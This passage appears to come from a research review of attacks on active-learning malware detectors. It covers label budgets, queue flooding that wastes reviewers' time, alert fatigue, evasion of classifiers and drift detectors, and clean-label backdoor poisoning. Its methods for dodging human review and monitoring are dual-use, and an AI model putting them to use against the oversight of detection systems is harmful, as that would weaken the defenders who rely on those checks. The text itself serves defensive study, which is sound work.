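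The new method still performed better at every budget. Catching near-copies is useful because they do turn up in practice, but Liu and colleagues argue that simpler tools, such as signatures of known malware, can often catch them. Companies most need machine learning for apps that differ from anything already labelled, and on those apps, 50 labels a month left more than half of the malware undetected.

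### Longer periods and harder data

*CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) tested the same four budgets on collections that cover up to 12 years. Its system also learns from unlabelled apps. It makes slightly altered copies of each app's features and trains the classifier to give the copies the same answer, using the classifier's confident predictions as pseudo-labels. For review, it selects apps that are close to the decision boundary, unlike any labelled app, or both. The table shows F1 scores from the paper's experiments, including its rerun of the 2023 method.

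| Collection | Years | Chen and colleagues, 50 labels a month | Chen and colleagues, 400 labels | *CITADEL*, 50 labels | *CITADEL*, 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIGraph | 2012–2018 | 89.2% | 92.4% | 90.1% | 93.5% |
| AndroZoo sample | 2019–2021 | 69.5% | 75.5% | 72.7% | 82.7% |
| LAMDA | 2013–2025 | 37.4% | 43.0% | 70.9% | 77.7% |
| MaMaDroid features | 2013–2025 | 22.0% | 30.0% | 30.9% | 44.9% |

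The score depends far more on the collection than on the number of labels. Going from 50 labels to 400 adds 3 to 14 points, while the same system with 400 labels scores 93.5% on one collection and 44.9% on another. On LAMDA, the 2023 method flagged about 90% of benign apps, which would make it useless. Some of the low scores on the two long collections may come from their final years, which contain so little malware that even a few false alarms pull the F1 score down.

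With 400 labels a month, the 2023 method also scored ten points lower on the AndroZoo sample in the rerun than originally reported. Haque and colleagues excluded the apps used for tuning from the later training data, which may explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues had kept the original procedure and reproduced the higher score almost exactly.

All of these detectors had other labels to learn from besides the 50. Chen and colleagues started with labels for a whole year's apps, more than 30,000 in all, and *CITADEL* started with labels for 40% of the apps from its first year. These starting labels make a difference. *SEED* (2026), another study of small monthly budgets, found that a detector based on the same kind of similarity learning generally did worse when only part of its data had labels.

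### Chosen labels against random ones

A detector that receives 400 new labels a month might improve simply because the labels are new. Haque and colleagues tested this by giving their system 400 randomly chosen labels instead, a comparison missing from the study of label delay by Muzaffar and colleagues. On LAMDA, the system's F1 score was 31% without any new labels, 36% with random ones and 76% with labels for the apps nearest the decision boundary. On APIGraph, the scores were 67%, 80% and 92%. The choice of apps therefore accounts for most of the gain on LAMDA and about half of it on APIGraph. The full selection rule improved on simply choosing the apps nearest the boundary by at most about two points.

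Results were less favorable on Windows files. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) compared selection rules on EMBER, a collection of 1.5 million files. One rule, BADGE, selects files that are uncertain and different from one another. The table shows detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate. A detector that was never retrained detected 56.6% of malware, and one that received every label detected 86.7%.

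| Share of new files labelled | Random choice | Entropy | BADGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67.0% | 59.4% | 69.0% |
| 2% | 72.4% | 63.0% | 73.5% |
| 5% | 75.1% | 78.2% | 79.6% |
| 10% | 79.0% | 85.5% | 84.8% |

Uncertainty sampling nearly matched full labelling when 10% of the files were labelled, but did clearly worse than random choice when only 1% or 2% were. Minnei and colleagues suggest that a very small batch can be unrepresentative, with too many outliers or too many files of one class, and can push the detector in the wrong direction. Choosing files purely for being unlike the rest produced a detector slightly worse than one that was never retrained. On their Android data, uncertainty sampling with a support vector machine beat random choice even at 1%, so the result depends on the data and the classifier.

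A tenth of EMBER is also a lot of files. Spread evenly over two years, it would be about 6,000 labels a month, or 200 a day. A company most needs its selection rule to work when its labeling budget is small, which is also when a poorly chosen batch does the most damage.

### Experiments without an opponent

The malware in all these collections is real, so the scores reflect whatever its writers did at the time to escape detection. But the files were fixed before the experiments began. Attackers could not see which files went to reviewers and send different ones the following week, and they could not influence a verdict. Miller and colleagues did add false labels, but they added them at random, and attackers have the least reason to cause random errors.

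The labels were also cleaner than a review team's would be. Chen and colleagues counted an app in their AndroZoo sample as malicious only if more than 15 engines flagged it, and as benign only if none did. This excluded every app with one to 15 detections, where engines disagree and a company would be most likely to want a human opinion.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge the danger of clean-label poisoning, in which an attacker could submit apps designed to make the detector uncertain, let analysts label them correctly, and gradually move the decision boundary so that other malware gets through. They say that every published active learning method shares this risk and that defending against it is an open problem. Haque and colleagues suggest, without reporting a test, that combining several selection criteria makes such an attack harder, and they leave stronger protection to future work. *Can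 Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) did attack one detector designed to keep up with changing malware, and found that neither the original work on that detector nor the other methods of continual updating had accounted for an adversary.

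## How can an attacker steer or use up reviewers' attention?

Active learning selects the items that look most uncertain for human review, so anyone who can add uncertain-looking items to the pool can influence what reviewers see. Some attackers try to keep their items away from reviewers, and others use selected items to plant a backdoor. But an attacker can do harm just by getting reviewers to label planted items. Those labels may teach the detector little or push it in the wrong direction, and reviewers have less time for the items that most need a human check.

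### How a small part of the pool can take most of the labels

Suppose a pool contains 10,000 items, none of them planted by an attacker. The classifier is highly uncertain about 200 of them, and reviewers can label 80 items. An attacker then adds 400 items about which the classifier is equally uncertain. These make up 3.8% of the enlarged pool but two-thirds of the 600 uncertain items. If the system can't tell the 600 apart, about 53 of the 80 labels go to the attacker's items.

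With *a* planted items, *u* honest items that look equally uncertain and a budget of *B* labels, the attacker can expect

B × a / (a + u)

labels, provided that a + u is at least B. The size of the pool isn't in the formula. A provider with a million honest items, 200 of them uncertain, would lose the same 53 labels to planted items that made up only 0.04% of its pool. A more accurate classifier may even make the attack cheaper, because it is uncertain about fewer honest items and the attacker has less to compete with.

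Random selection gives every item the same chance of being labeled, so the attacker's items get 3.8% of the labels, or about three. The provider could also split the budget, choosing 40 items by uncertainty and 40 at random. The table shows where the 80 labels would go on average.

| Selection | Attacker's items | Uncertain honest items | Other honest items |
|---|---|---|---|
| By uncertainty, no attack | 0 | 80 | 0 |
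| By uncertainty | 53 | 27 | 0 |
| Half by uncertainty, half at random | 28 | 14 | 38 |
| At random | 3 | 2 | 75 |

Splitting the budget between random choice and selection by uncertainty roughly halves the attacker's share, but it also halves the number of uncertain honest items reviewers see. Random choice therefore helps keep planted items from dominating the training data, but it doesn't restore the reviews lost to the attack. To get back to reviewing 80 uncertain honest items using uncertainty alone, the provider would need a budget of 240 reviews.

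The attacker does even better if the model is less certain about the planted items than about any others. Then 80 planted items, less than 1% of the pool, are enough to use up every label. A system that requires variety within each batch would reject most near-copies, so the attacker needs items that differ from one another. This isn't hard for malware writers, who already produce large numbers of distinct files to evade detection, as Brad Miller and colleagues noted in 2015.

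When a system sends every item above a fixed uncertainty threshold for review, planted items add to the reviewers' work without displacing honest items. Malware experts in the study by Aonzo and colleagues averaged 87 seconds per item. At that rate, an increase from 200 reviews to 600 lengthens the work from just under five hours to 14 and a half.

The attacker can often guess the selection rule because, as Zhi and colleagues note, uncertainty-based rules are the most widely used. Malware researchers even share a standard labeling budget. All the methods compared in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) use a quota of 400 labels a month.

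### The first attacks on selection

*Sampling Attack against Active Learning in Adversarial Environment* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2012) treats the problem as a game between an attacker and an active learner, in settings such as intrusion detection and spam filtering. It proposes an adding attack, which puts items into the pool, and a deleting attack, which takes items out. Both made a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each feature as separate evidence, sample less efficiently, so it learned less from its labels. Adding is the more realistic threat in email, because a spammer can send any number of messages but can't normally delete other people's. The closest a spammer can come to deletion is to hold back messages the filter would have learned from.

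Two years later, Brad Miller and colleagues included an attack on a support vector machine in their open-problem paper, which also proposed a software testbed for such experiments. They used two classes of artificial points scattered around centres four units apart. The best possible boundary is the straight line midway between the centres, which misclassifies about 2% of points.

In each round, the classifier selected the point nearest its boundary for labeling and then retrained. The attacker made the classifier worse by adding one point per round, close enough to the boundary to be selected and placed where its label would reduce accuracy most.

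This experiment showed that the attack can work, but under conditions that strongly favoured the attacker. David Miller, Hu, Qiu and Kesidis raised several objections in their 2017 review, *Adversarial Learning*. (David Miller, of Pennsylvania State University, is not Brad Miller, then at Berkeley.) The attacker knew the true distribution of both classes, which even an insider would not know and which would be enough to build the best possible classifier. The attacker also knew the exact boundary after every round. An outsider would have to find it by probing the classifier intensively before the next retraining, and the number of probes grows with the number of features. The experiment had two features, while document and image classifiers may have tens or hundreds of thousands.

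They also suspected that the attack depended on reviewers' mistakes. They found the 2014 paper unclear on this point, but read it as allowing the reviewer to give a planted point the wrong label. If so, the damage might have come from bad labels rather than from the attacker's influence over which points got labels.

### The same attack without reviewer errors

The 2017 team repeated the experiment with a reviewer who always labelled points according to the best possible boundary. Their classifier began with ten labelled points and 190 unlabelled ones, plus ten more for turning its scores into probabilities. Before each label, the attacker went through these steps:

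1. Move a copy of every point in the training pool straight onto the current boundary. This gives a large set of candidates about which the classifier is as uncertain as possible.
2. Estimate the expected utility of each candidate. To do this, suppose that it gets one label, retrain the classifier, and measure how much probability the retrained classifier gives to the known labels and to the likely labels of everything else. Repeat with the other label, and average the two results according to how likely each label is.
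3. Add the candidate with the lowest expected utility to the pool.

In the first round, one of the 191 unlabelled items, about 0.5% of the pool, belonged to the attacker, and that item received the only label. Under strict uncertainty sampling, the same thing happened in every round.

The attack did damage even though the labels were correct. In a single run, the classifier's boundary visibly tilted after nine labels. Over ten runs, the attack reduced accuracy for about the first 15 labels, but the classifier then recovered. By then its boundary was close to the best possible one, and correctly labelled points beside it may have helped refine it. The researchers thought wrong labels would probably have made the damage last.

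The attack delayed learning much longer on handwritten digits than on the artificial points. The digit task was to tell fives from sixes, using 784 pixel values as features. Uncertainty sampling went from being the best selection rule to the worst when the attack was introduced.

The digit experiment is less convincing evidence about reviewer errors. Some of the planted images looked like a five and a six laid over each other, so they had no correct label. The reviewer was a support vector machine trained on all the digits, and it had to choose a digit. A person could have answered "neither", which would have kept the image out of the training data but still taken up the reviewer's time. David Miller's team point out elsewhere in the review that human reviewers can reject items this way.

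### Mixing selection rules

As a defence, they had the system choose at random, for each label, between uncertainty sampling, which picks the most uncertain item, and another rule. The other rule was either random selection or maximum expected utility, which picks the item whose label should help most. They kept some uncertainty sampling because it is good at discovering unknown classes. The table gives the results on the digits.

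| Selection rule | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | Best | Worst |
| Expected utility only | Fastest start, then settles at a higher error | Fastest start, then settles at a higher error |
| Random only | Poor | Good |
| Uncertainty mixed with expected utility | All the mixtures perform about equally | Better as the share of expected utility rises from 25% to 75% |

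Using expected utility to choose 75% of the items to label made error fall quickly and steadily under attack. The mixtures also worked on the artificial points, ending up more accurate than random selection. Expected utility does badly on its own because it tends to choose many items from one class, and the occasional uncertain item corrects that.

The test probably overstates how well the defence works, because the attacker planted the items with the lowest expected utility and the defender looked for those with the highest. An attacker who knew that the defender mixed two rules could plant items that score well on both. If the estimates of utility are good, those items would help the classifier, but they would still use up labels that would otherwise go to items the attacker didn't plant.

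Expected utility also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to retrain the classifier for each candidate and each possible label. With the 10,400 items in the earlier example, it has to retrain the classifier 20,800 times to choose one item. Random selection needs no such calculation but wastes more labels, as Haque and colleagues found with Android apps.

### How much the attacker has to know

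The team's 2017 attacker no longer knew the true distribution or the reviewer's mistakes, but still knew the labelled data, the pool and the current boundary. The team had itself argued that full knowledge of a classifier is a reasonable assumption only if the classifier is public or the attacker is an insider.

An outsider could try to copy the classifier by sending it items and recording its answers. The review cites work in which perhaps ten thousand queries or more were enough to imitate a commercial machine-learning service. But those queries were random and looked nothing like genuine items, and David Miller's team argue that a defender could notice even a few dozen of them.

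By 2019, David Miller had become more willing to assume a well-informed attacker. In *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), he, Xiang and Kesidis accept that an attacker may plausibly know everything about a classifier, because secrecy is an unreliable protection. They think the attacker is less likely to also know about a separate detector that looks for abnormal inputs. Such a detector can find planted items more easily if the attacker adds more of them or if they look stranger.

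An attacker may also reach the boundary without knowing where it is. If malware developers modify a program a little at a time and stop as soon as public scanning services no longer flag it, the program will usually end up just across the boundary.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tested this kind of attack on Android malware. The attackers added pieces of code from harmless apps, up to 100 per app, and left the malicious code in place. The least informed attacker could see only the detector's verdicts and added pieces at random. Averaged over the detectors that could be fooled, this attacker got 62% of detected malware through. The attacker who knew the whole model got 96% through.

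### When altered malware enters the monthly review

In those tests, Herzog and colleagues kept the altered apps out of retraining. They then included altered apps in retraining, which is the closest test here of the boundary attack on real security data. They trained each detector on Google Play apps from 2021 and updated it every month until the end of 2024 with labels for 400 apps. Most detectors selected the apps they were least confident about. From January 2022, an attacker with full knowledge altered every malicious app, stopping once the detector classified it as benign. The altered version then replaced the original in the pool.

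The collection averages about 470 malicious apps a month, so altered malware could in principle have filled the whole quota. The table shows results for five detectors from July 2022 onwards. Evasion is the share of malware that the detector would have caught unaltered but missed after alteration.

| Detector | F1 score without attack | F1 score under attack | Evasion, altered apps kept out of retraining | Evasion, altered apps in the pool |
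|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, a linear support vector machine | 30.5% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Random forest, a set of decision trees | 38.3% | 7.5% | 100% | 80% |
| The 2023 detector of Chen and colleagues | 38.1% | 7.2% | 100% | 83% |
| DRMD, trained by reinforcement learning | 43.6% | 32.3% | 100% | 26% |
| MalSets, a new design by Herzog and colleagues | 38.4% | 38.4% | 0% | 0% |

The scores are low even without an attack, perhaps partly because this collection counts an app as malicious if as few as two antivirus engines flag it. The sharp drop under attack comes largely from evasion, and the experiment can't show how much of it came from the altered apps taking up a share of the labels. Measuring that would require a second run in which the detectors received labels for randomly chosen apps.

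The evasion figures show that an attacker takes a risk by drawing labels to genuine malware, because each label gives the defender an example of the disguise. When altered apps entered the pool, reviewers correctly labelled some of them as malware, and several detectors learned to recognise the disguise. DRMD, which had been completely open to evasion, ended up missing only about a quarter of the malware it would otherwise have caught, but DREBIN learned nothing useful.

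An attacker could add suspicious-looking features to a harmless app until the detector's classification is uncertain. A reviewer who then labels the app correctly spends time on it but learns nothing about the attacker's malware. *Trust Under Siege* (2025), a study of Android apps made to look malicious to antivirus engines, lists wasted analyst time among the dangers but doesn't measure it.

Decoys could also work against MalSets. Adding features to an app can raise its score but never lower it, so an attacker could bring a harmless app up to the boundary, though they couldn't bring malware down to it by adding harmless code. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might poison the system by adding malicious features to benign apps.

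### Flooding the people instead of the model

An attacker may only want to keep the reviewers busy, regardless of what the detector learns. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, compare this with an ordinary denial-of-service attack, which floods a server with requests until it can't answer genuine ones. In the informational version, the attacker uses feints to set off so many alerts that the operators can't give enough attention to the real attack among them.

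In their model, alerts arrive one after another. The operator can see an alert's category but has to inspect it to find out whether the attack behind it is real. The operator is more likely to decide correctly with more time, but the next alert interrupts the inspection. Without any defence, the risk grows with the arrival rate of alerts multiplied by the time an inspection takes.

Their remedy is to highlight only some alerts and leave the rest in the background. As a simplified example of why this can help, suppose every inspection needs 87 uninterrupted seconds and anything shorter is worthless. If alerts arrive at random, one every 87 seconds on average, the operator has enough time for e⁻¹ of them, or 37%. If feints double the rate, the figure falls to e⁻², or 14%. The table shows the effect of highlighting fewer alerts at the doubled rate.

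| Alerts highlighted | Highlighted alerts that get a full inspection | All alerts that get a full inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Every one | 14% | 14% |
| Every second one | 41% | 20% |
| Every third one | 68% | 23% |
| Every fourth one | 86% | 21% |

Ignoring two alerts out of three is the best policy in this case, but it still leaves the operator well below the original 37%. Huang and Zhu reach the same general conclusion from their fuller model, in which risk is lowest at some intermediate level of deliberate inattention. Their results also come from calculation rather than from observing operators at work. A real system would have to vary which alerts it highlights, because an attacker who could predict when alerts would not be highlighted would time the real attack for then.

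A fixed labelling budget partly protects reviewers from this kind of overload. Planted items can take up places in the day's batch, but they can't make it longer or interrupt the reviewer. Live alerts, and systems that send everything above a threshold for review, have no such limit.

### How overloaded analysts already are

Security teams can have far too many alerts before anyone tries to distract them. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at an Illinois supercomputing centre whose security team had nine people. The centre's monitoring produced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, although a router handled some automatically from 2020. Only about 0.01% of the alerts were connected with successful attacks.

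Of the alerts, 49% correctly reported activity that had a legitimate explanation, and at least 27% came from attacks that failed. Attackers therefore caused more than a quarter of the alerts, thousands a day, whether or not they meant to keep reviewers busy. A single break-in in November 2021 set off about 1,100 alerts, 1,069 of them from one series of login attempts.

Better detection rules can reduce this multiplication. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of intrusion detection rules, found that rules create significantly more work for analysts if they don't limit repeated alerts or don't separate failed attacks from successful ones. Both faults would also let an attacker flood analysts with fewer actions, because each one would produce more alerts.

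The centre is a research network open to outside users, so its numbers may not apply to companies. A 2023 survey by the security vendor Vectra AI, cited in *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026), gives a lower average of 4,484 alerts a day. Teams said they couldn't deal with 67% of them and that 83% were false alarms. These are the teams' own estimates, and Vectra AI sells products meant to solve the problem.

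Overload also changes how analysts work. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe analysts who suppress whole classes of alerts, skim by severity or rely too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign. Skilled attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots. A flood of alerts could therefore do harm long after it ends if the team responds with a suppression rule and never removes it.

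According to *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026), the most serious failures come from sudden surges in alerts, not from the usual volume. If so, an attacker may need to keep up the flood of decoys only while the real attack is under way.

### Does a queue full of false alarms make people worse at judging?

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested the effect of false alarm rates on 51 volunteers at a university, recruited from computing mailing lists, the IT security office and security courses. Each judged 50 alerts about users who had apparently logged in from two distant places within an impossibly short time. Half of the alerts were false alarms for one group, and 86% were for the other.

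| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks that participants escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alerts that were real attacks | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The extra false alarms did not make people miss significantly more attacks. The share of escalations that were correct fell from 80% to 33%, mostly because of the mix of alerts. The first group wrongly escalated about a fifth of its false alarms. If the second group had judged as well, it would have escalated about nine of its 43 false alarms and six of its seven real attacks, and about 39% of its escalations would have been correct.

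The effect on time was clearer, as the second group took 40% longer to review the same number of alerts. The sessions lasted about an hour, so the experiment didn't test the effect of weeks of false alarms. People may also miss more attacks when attacks become much rarer. The paper cites a 2018 experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails only when 99% of the messages were harmless.

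The two groups happen to resemble the review queue in the example at the start of this section. Without an attack, roughly half of the 80 most uncertain items should be malicious, if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. If the attacker's 400 items are all harmless decoys, only about 13 of the 80 are malicious, and 83% are harmless. If reviewers slowed down as much as the volunteers did, a team with time for 80 items would finish fewer than 60, and only about 20 of those would be uncertain honest items. This estimate applies a result about login alerts to a different task, and none of these studies of overload measured an active learning queue while someone was deliberately filling it.

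## How can malicious content avoid being sent for review?

An attacker can keep malicious content out of review by writing it so that the classifier labels it benign with high confidence. The system then lets the item through without review, so nobody produces the label that would correct the mistake. If the attacker floods the review queue instead, a reviewer might still open the real attack.

Suppose a classifier gives one malicious file a 0.45 probability of being malicious and another 0.02. With a cut-off of 0.5, it passes both.

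| | File scored 0.45 | File scored 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's verdict | Benign | Benign |
| Entropy | 0.993 bits | 0.141 bits |
| Place in the queue under uncertainty sampling | Near the top | Near the bottom |
| Label | A reviewer marks it malicious | None |
| Effect on the next classifier | Learns from the mistake | Likely to repeat it |

Giving a malicious file a score of 0.02 is a bigger mistake than giving it a doubtful score, but uncertainty sampling can't correct it because it sends only files with doubtful scores to a reviewer. A system that labels unreviewed files benign by default, like the one Brad Miller's team built in 2015, would then train on the file as an example of harmless software.

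This can happen without any effort to avoid review, as it did with the ransomware family Mecor, which uncertainty sampling never selected.

To avoid review deliberately, an attacker has to do more than get malware past the detector. Someone who stops editing a file as soon as it passes will probably end up with a score near 0.45, and a reviewer may see the file the next day. Lowering the score to 0.02 is harder for an attacker who sees only verdicts, because both scores produce the same verdict. Keeping scores private therefore gives defenders some protection.

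### Why a confident score can be wrong

If the classifier's probabilities were accurate, only two in every 100 files scored 0.02 would be malicious. But that accuracy depends on new files resembling the training data. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out in *CADE* that a classifier's probabilities must add up to 1 across the classes it knows. These probabilities measure whether a file fits one class better than another, so a file that fits neither can still get a confident verdict. Neural networks that fit their training data too closely are especially prone to this, as He and colleagues note.

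In *Transcending Transcend*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) tested how well low confidence picks out mistakes. They trained a linear support vector machine on Android apps from 2014 and ran it on apps from the next four years, withholding doubtful verdicts so an expert could check them. Withholding the least confident verdicts raised the average F1 score on the remaining apps only from 0.46 to 0.53, and it also withheld many correct verdicts. Their own method, Transcendent, raised the score from 0.48 to 0.83.

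### Measuring how unfamiliar an item is

The usual remedy for confident mistakes is a drift detector, a separate program that scores how much each new item differs from the training data. Reviewers then get the items that differ most, regardless of how the classifier labels them.

CADE measures unfamiliarity as distance. It trains a neural network called an autoencoder to compress each item into a few numbers and then rebuild the original from them. In one experiment it compressed 1,340 features into seven numbers. Training minimises the average of

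‖x − x̂‖² + λ[(1 − y)d² + y · max(0, m − d)²]

The first term is the error in rebuilding item x as x̂. The second term compares pairs of items, where d is the distance between their compressed versions and y is 0 if the items share a class and 1 if they don't. It pulls items of the same class together and pushes items of different classes apart until they are at least m from each other. The constant λ balances the two terms.

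CADE then finds the centre of each class and scores a new item by

|distance to the centre − median distance for that class| ÷ spread of those distances

An item's final score is its lowest score for any class, and an item with a final score above 3.5 counts as drifting. Suppose benign files have a median distance of 1.0 from their centre and a spread of 0.2. A new file at a distance of 1.9 scores 4.5 for the benign class, so it counts as drifting unless it scores 3.5 or less for the malicious class. If the spread were 0.5, the same file would score 1.8 for the benign class and would not count as drifting.

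In one test, a classifier trained on an older Android collection had an F1 score of 0.70 on a newer one. Adding labels for 150 apps chosen by CADE raised the score to 0.92, while 150 chosen by Transcend, the predecessor of Transcendent, raised it only to 0.76. Yang, Guo and colleagues left attacks on CADE to future work.

Transcendent uses p-values from a statistical method called conformal prediction. An item's p-value for a class is the share of known examples in that class that are at least as strange as the item. If five out of seven known benign apps are at least as strange as a new one, its p-value for the benign class is 0.71. Two scores follow from the p-values:

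- Credibility is the p-value for the class that the classifier predicted.
- Confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class.

With p-values of 0.32 for the predicted class and 0.08 for the other, credibility is 0.32 and confidence is 0.92. Low credibility suggests the item doesn't belong with the training data.

The result depends on what counts as strange. For their support vector machine, Barbero and colleagues count an app as stranger the closer it lies to the decision boundary. Files that the classifier labels benign with high confidence lie far from the boundary, so Transcendent treats them as very typical benign files. Among files labelled benign, this version therefore ranks files in the same order as uncertainty sampling, and differs mainly in how it sets the threshold for each class. In two of the three versions tested, the classifier would have missed all the malware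 that Transcendent withheld. The withheld malware therefore needed checking, but malware misclassified with high confidence could still get through.

### Getting past the classifier and the drift detector together

In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Mingyue Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked the classifier and the drift detector at once. In their experiments, reviewers examine the 500 most unfamiliar items from one month and block any malware among them, so malware succeeds only if the classifier labels it benign and it stays out of those 500.

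| | BODMAS, Windows files | AndroZoo, Android apps |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 4,741 malicious, 17,565 benign | 4,542 malicious, 40,947 benign |
| Month under review | November 2019: 2,494 malicious, 3,718 benign | February 2020: 406 malicious, 3,697 benign |
| Share of the month that reviewers see | 8% | 12% |
| Features that the attacker may change | 17 of 2,381 | All 16,978 |

The attacker has a random 10% of the defender's training data and no access to the defender's models. The attacker uses that data to train stand-in models, either a classifier or an autoencoder like CADE's, and looks for a single change that makes malware look benign to the stand-in. The attacker then applies that change to every malicious file. The change can only increase feature values, because adding material to a program is much easier than removing it without breaking something. The researchers altered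 only the feature values, so the results assume that an attacker could build working programs with those values.

The classifier alone was easy to evade. The table shows the share of malware it classified as benign, averaged over 30 runs. The sizes for BODMAS are limits on a scale where each feature runs from 0 to 1, and those for AndroZoo are numbers of features.

| Data | Limit on the change | Designed on a stand-in classifier | Designed on a small stand-in autoencoder |
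|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS | 0.25 | 77.7% | 78.5% |
| BODMAS | 0.5 | 97.6% | 92.5% |
| BODMAS | 0.75 | 100% | 95.4% |
| BODMAS | 1 | 100% | 95.6% |
| AndroZoo | 50 features | 72.1% | 72.2% |
| AndroZoo | 100 features | 74.3% | 73.6% |
| AndroZoo | 200 features | 98.3% | 95.3% |
| AndroZoo | 500 features | 98.9% | 95.4% |

Larger changes fool the classifier more often, but once a change was already large, making it larger could reduce the share of malware that got past both the classifier and CADE. Extreme feature values push a file deep into the classifier's benign region, but they also form patterns that were absent from the training data of CADE's autoencoder, so it places the file far from the benign centre. On AndroZoo, going from 50 to 100 features raised the attacker's success against the classifier by about two points but lowered success against both defences together. This joint success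 could recover at 200 features, when the attacker had more useful features to choose from.

Changes designed using a stand-in classifier lost effectiveness against CADE faster than those designed using a stand-in autoencoder, because the classifier-based changes were not designed to keep files close to the benign centre.

The order was reversed against Transcendent, where large changes designed on the stand-in classifier did better. This version of Transcendent measured distance from a boundary drawn in the autoencoder's compressed space. When a file is far from both the benign centre and that boundary, CADE flags it but Transcendent accepts it as typical.

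Transcendent did much worse when it used the classifier's own last layer instead of an autoencoder. Attackers fooled both the classifier and Transcendent much more often, and their choice of stand-in model mattered less. The classifier's last layer isn't trained to keep the two classes far apart, so malware doesn't have to move as far to look benign. The two defences also rely on the same internal features, so one change can fool both.

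### When planted files work against the attacker

Yang, Lie and Papernot also tested a clean-label backdoor. The attacker adds the same change to benign files, this time as a backdoor pattern, and submits them. Reviewers correctly label the files benign, and the defender retrains both models. The attacker then adds the pattern to malware.

The attacker's planted files must look unfamiliar enough for the drift detector to select them for training, but later malware with the same pattern must look familiar. Retraining could make that possible, because both models will by then have been trained on the pattern. To isolate the effect of poisoning, the researchers added only planted files at retraining, choosing those that looked most unfamiliar. A real update would also include genuine files.

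The evasion tests used the same changes, so the results show how much the planting itself added to evasion. The table gives the share of malware that the classifier labeled benign before and after poisoning.

| Data | Limit on the pattern | Planted files | Designed on a stand-in classifier | Designed on a small stand-in autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS | 0.25 | 1,000 | 77.7% → 85.5% | 78.5% → 73.7% |
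| BODMAS | 1 | 100 | 100% → 100% | 95.6% → 87.1% |
| BODMAS | 1 | 1,000 | 100% → 100% | 95.6% → 91.3% |
| AndroZoo | 50 features | 4,000 | 72.1% → 87.8% | 72.2% → 87.3% |
| AndroZoo | 500 features | 500 | 98.9% → 99.98% | 95.4% → 99.6% |
| AndroZoo | 500 features | 4,000 | 98.9% → 99.98% | 95.4% → 99.7% |

Poisoning helped most when the pattern was small. A large pattern fooled the classifier almost every time without poisoning, so its near-perfect success after poisoning is little evidence that the planted files helped. On BODMAS, poisoning with patterns designed using the small autoencoder made the attack less successful.

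Planting more files could also reduce joint success against CADE, and against Transcendent when it used an autoencoder. According to the researchers, an autoencoder must keep the compressed versions of the planted files distinct to rebuild each file accurately. Space near the benign centre is limited, so as it fills up, the autoencoder moves files with the pattern further out. Malware carrying the pattern moves with them and looks less familiar.

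Their measurements only partly support this. The next table shows how the average distance from the benign centre changed as the number of planted files rose from 100 to 1,000 on BODMAS and from 500 to 4,000 on AndroZoo. Distances are comparable only within a row.

| Data | Numbers in CADE's compressed version | Pattern from a stand-in classifier | Pattern from a small stand-in autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
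| BODMAS | 8 | 1.77 → 1.67 | 1.15 → 2.33 |
| BODMAS | 128 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.63 → 0.59 |
| AndroZoo | 8 | 1.03 → 0.87 | 1.88 → 1.98 |
| AndroZoo | 128 | 0.79 → 0.89 | 1.72 → 2.39 |

Crowding is clearest for patterns designed to sit close to the benign centre. On BODMAS, where there was more room, extra planted files moved the pattern slightly closer to the centre, which is what the attacker wants. Defenders therefore can't rely on crowding for protection.

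### How much protection drift-based selection gives

These experiments support using a drift detector that works differently from the classifier. An attacker then has to satisfy two conditions that can conflict, and a change that works perfectly against one model may fail against the other. However, He and colleagues found that CADE can miss changes that matter only to a particular classifier, because it learns nothing from that classifier.

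Reviewing 500 items also catches some malware by chance. If drift scores were random, reviewers would still see 8% of the BODMAS files, so an attack that always fooled the classifier would succeed 92% of the time. A drift detector helps against such an attack only to the extent that it lowers the success rate below 92%, and a detector that scores altered malware as typical could do worse than random selection.

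In these tests, an altered file escaped review if it ranked below the month's 500 most unfamiliar items. An attacker who also submitted hundreds of very unfamiliar but harmless files could push malware out of the top 500. Yang, Lie and Papernot didn't test this combination. The Windows tests by Minnei and colleagues showed that unfamiliar items aren't always useful to learn from.

Some defenders watch for an overall shift in the classifier's scores instead of ranking individual files. Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, attacked this kind of monitoring on the BODMAS malware dataset, with full knowledge of the classifier. Larger changes fooled the classifier more often but also shifted the scores more. With very small changes, a penalty for moving far from the original file reduced one measure of the shift, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,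 from 0.018 to 0.012.

This statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of the original and altered malware, so a value of 0.012 means that the share of malware called benign rose by at most 1.2 percentage points. The attack was hard to notice at that setting because it had little effect. Real monitoring would be less sensitive because the malware would be mixed with a much larger number of benign files.

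### What random audits would find

A defender can also send reviewers a small random sample of the items that the classifier labels benign with high confidence. An attacker can't lower an item's chance of selection by changing its features, as long as the item stays in that group. Mixing random selection with uncertainty sampling, as in the defences against flooding, has a similar effect.

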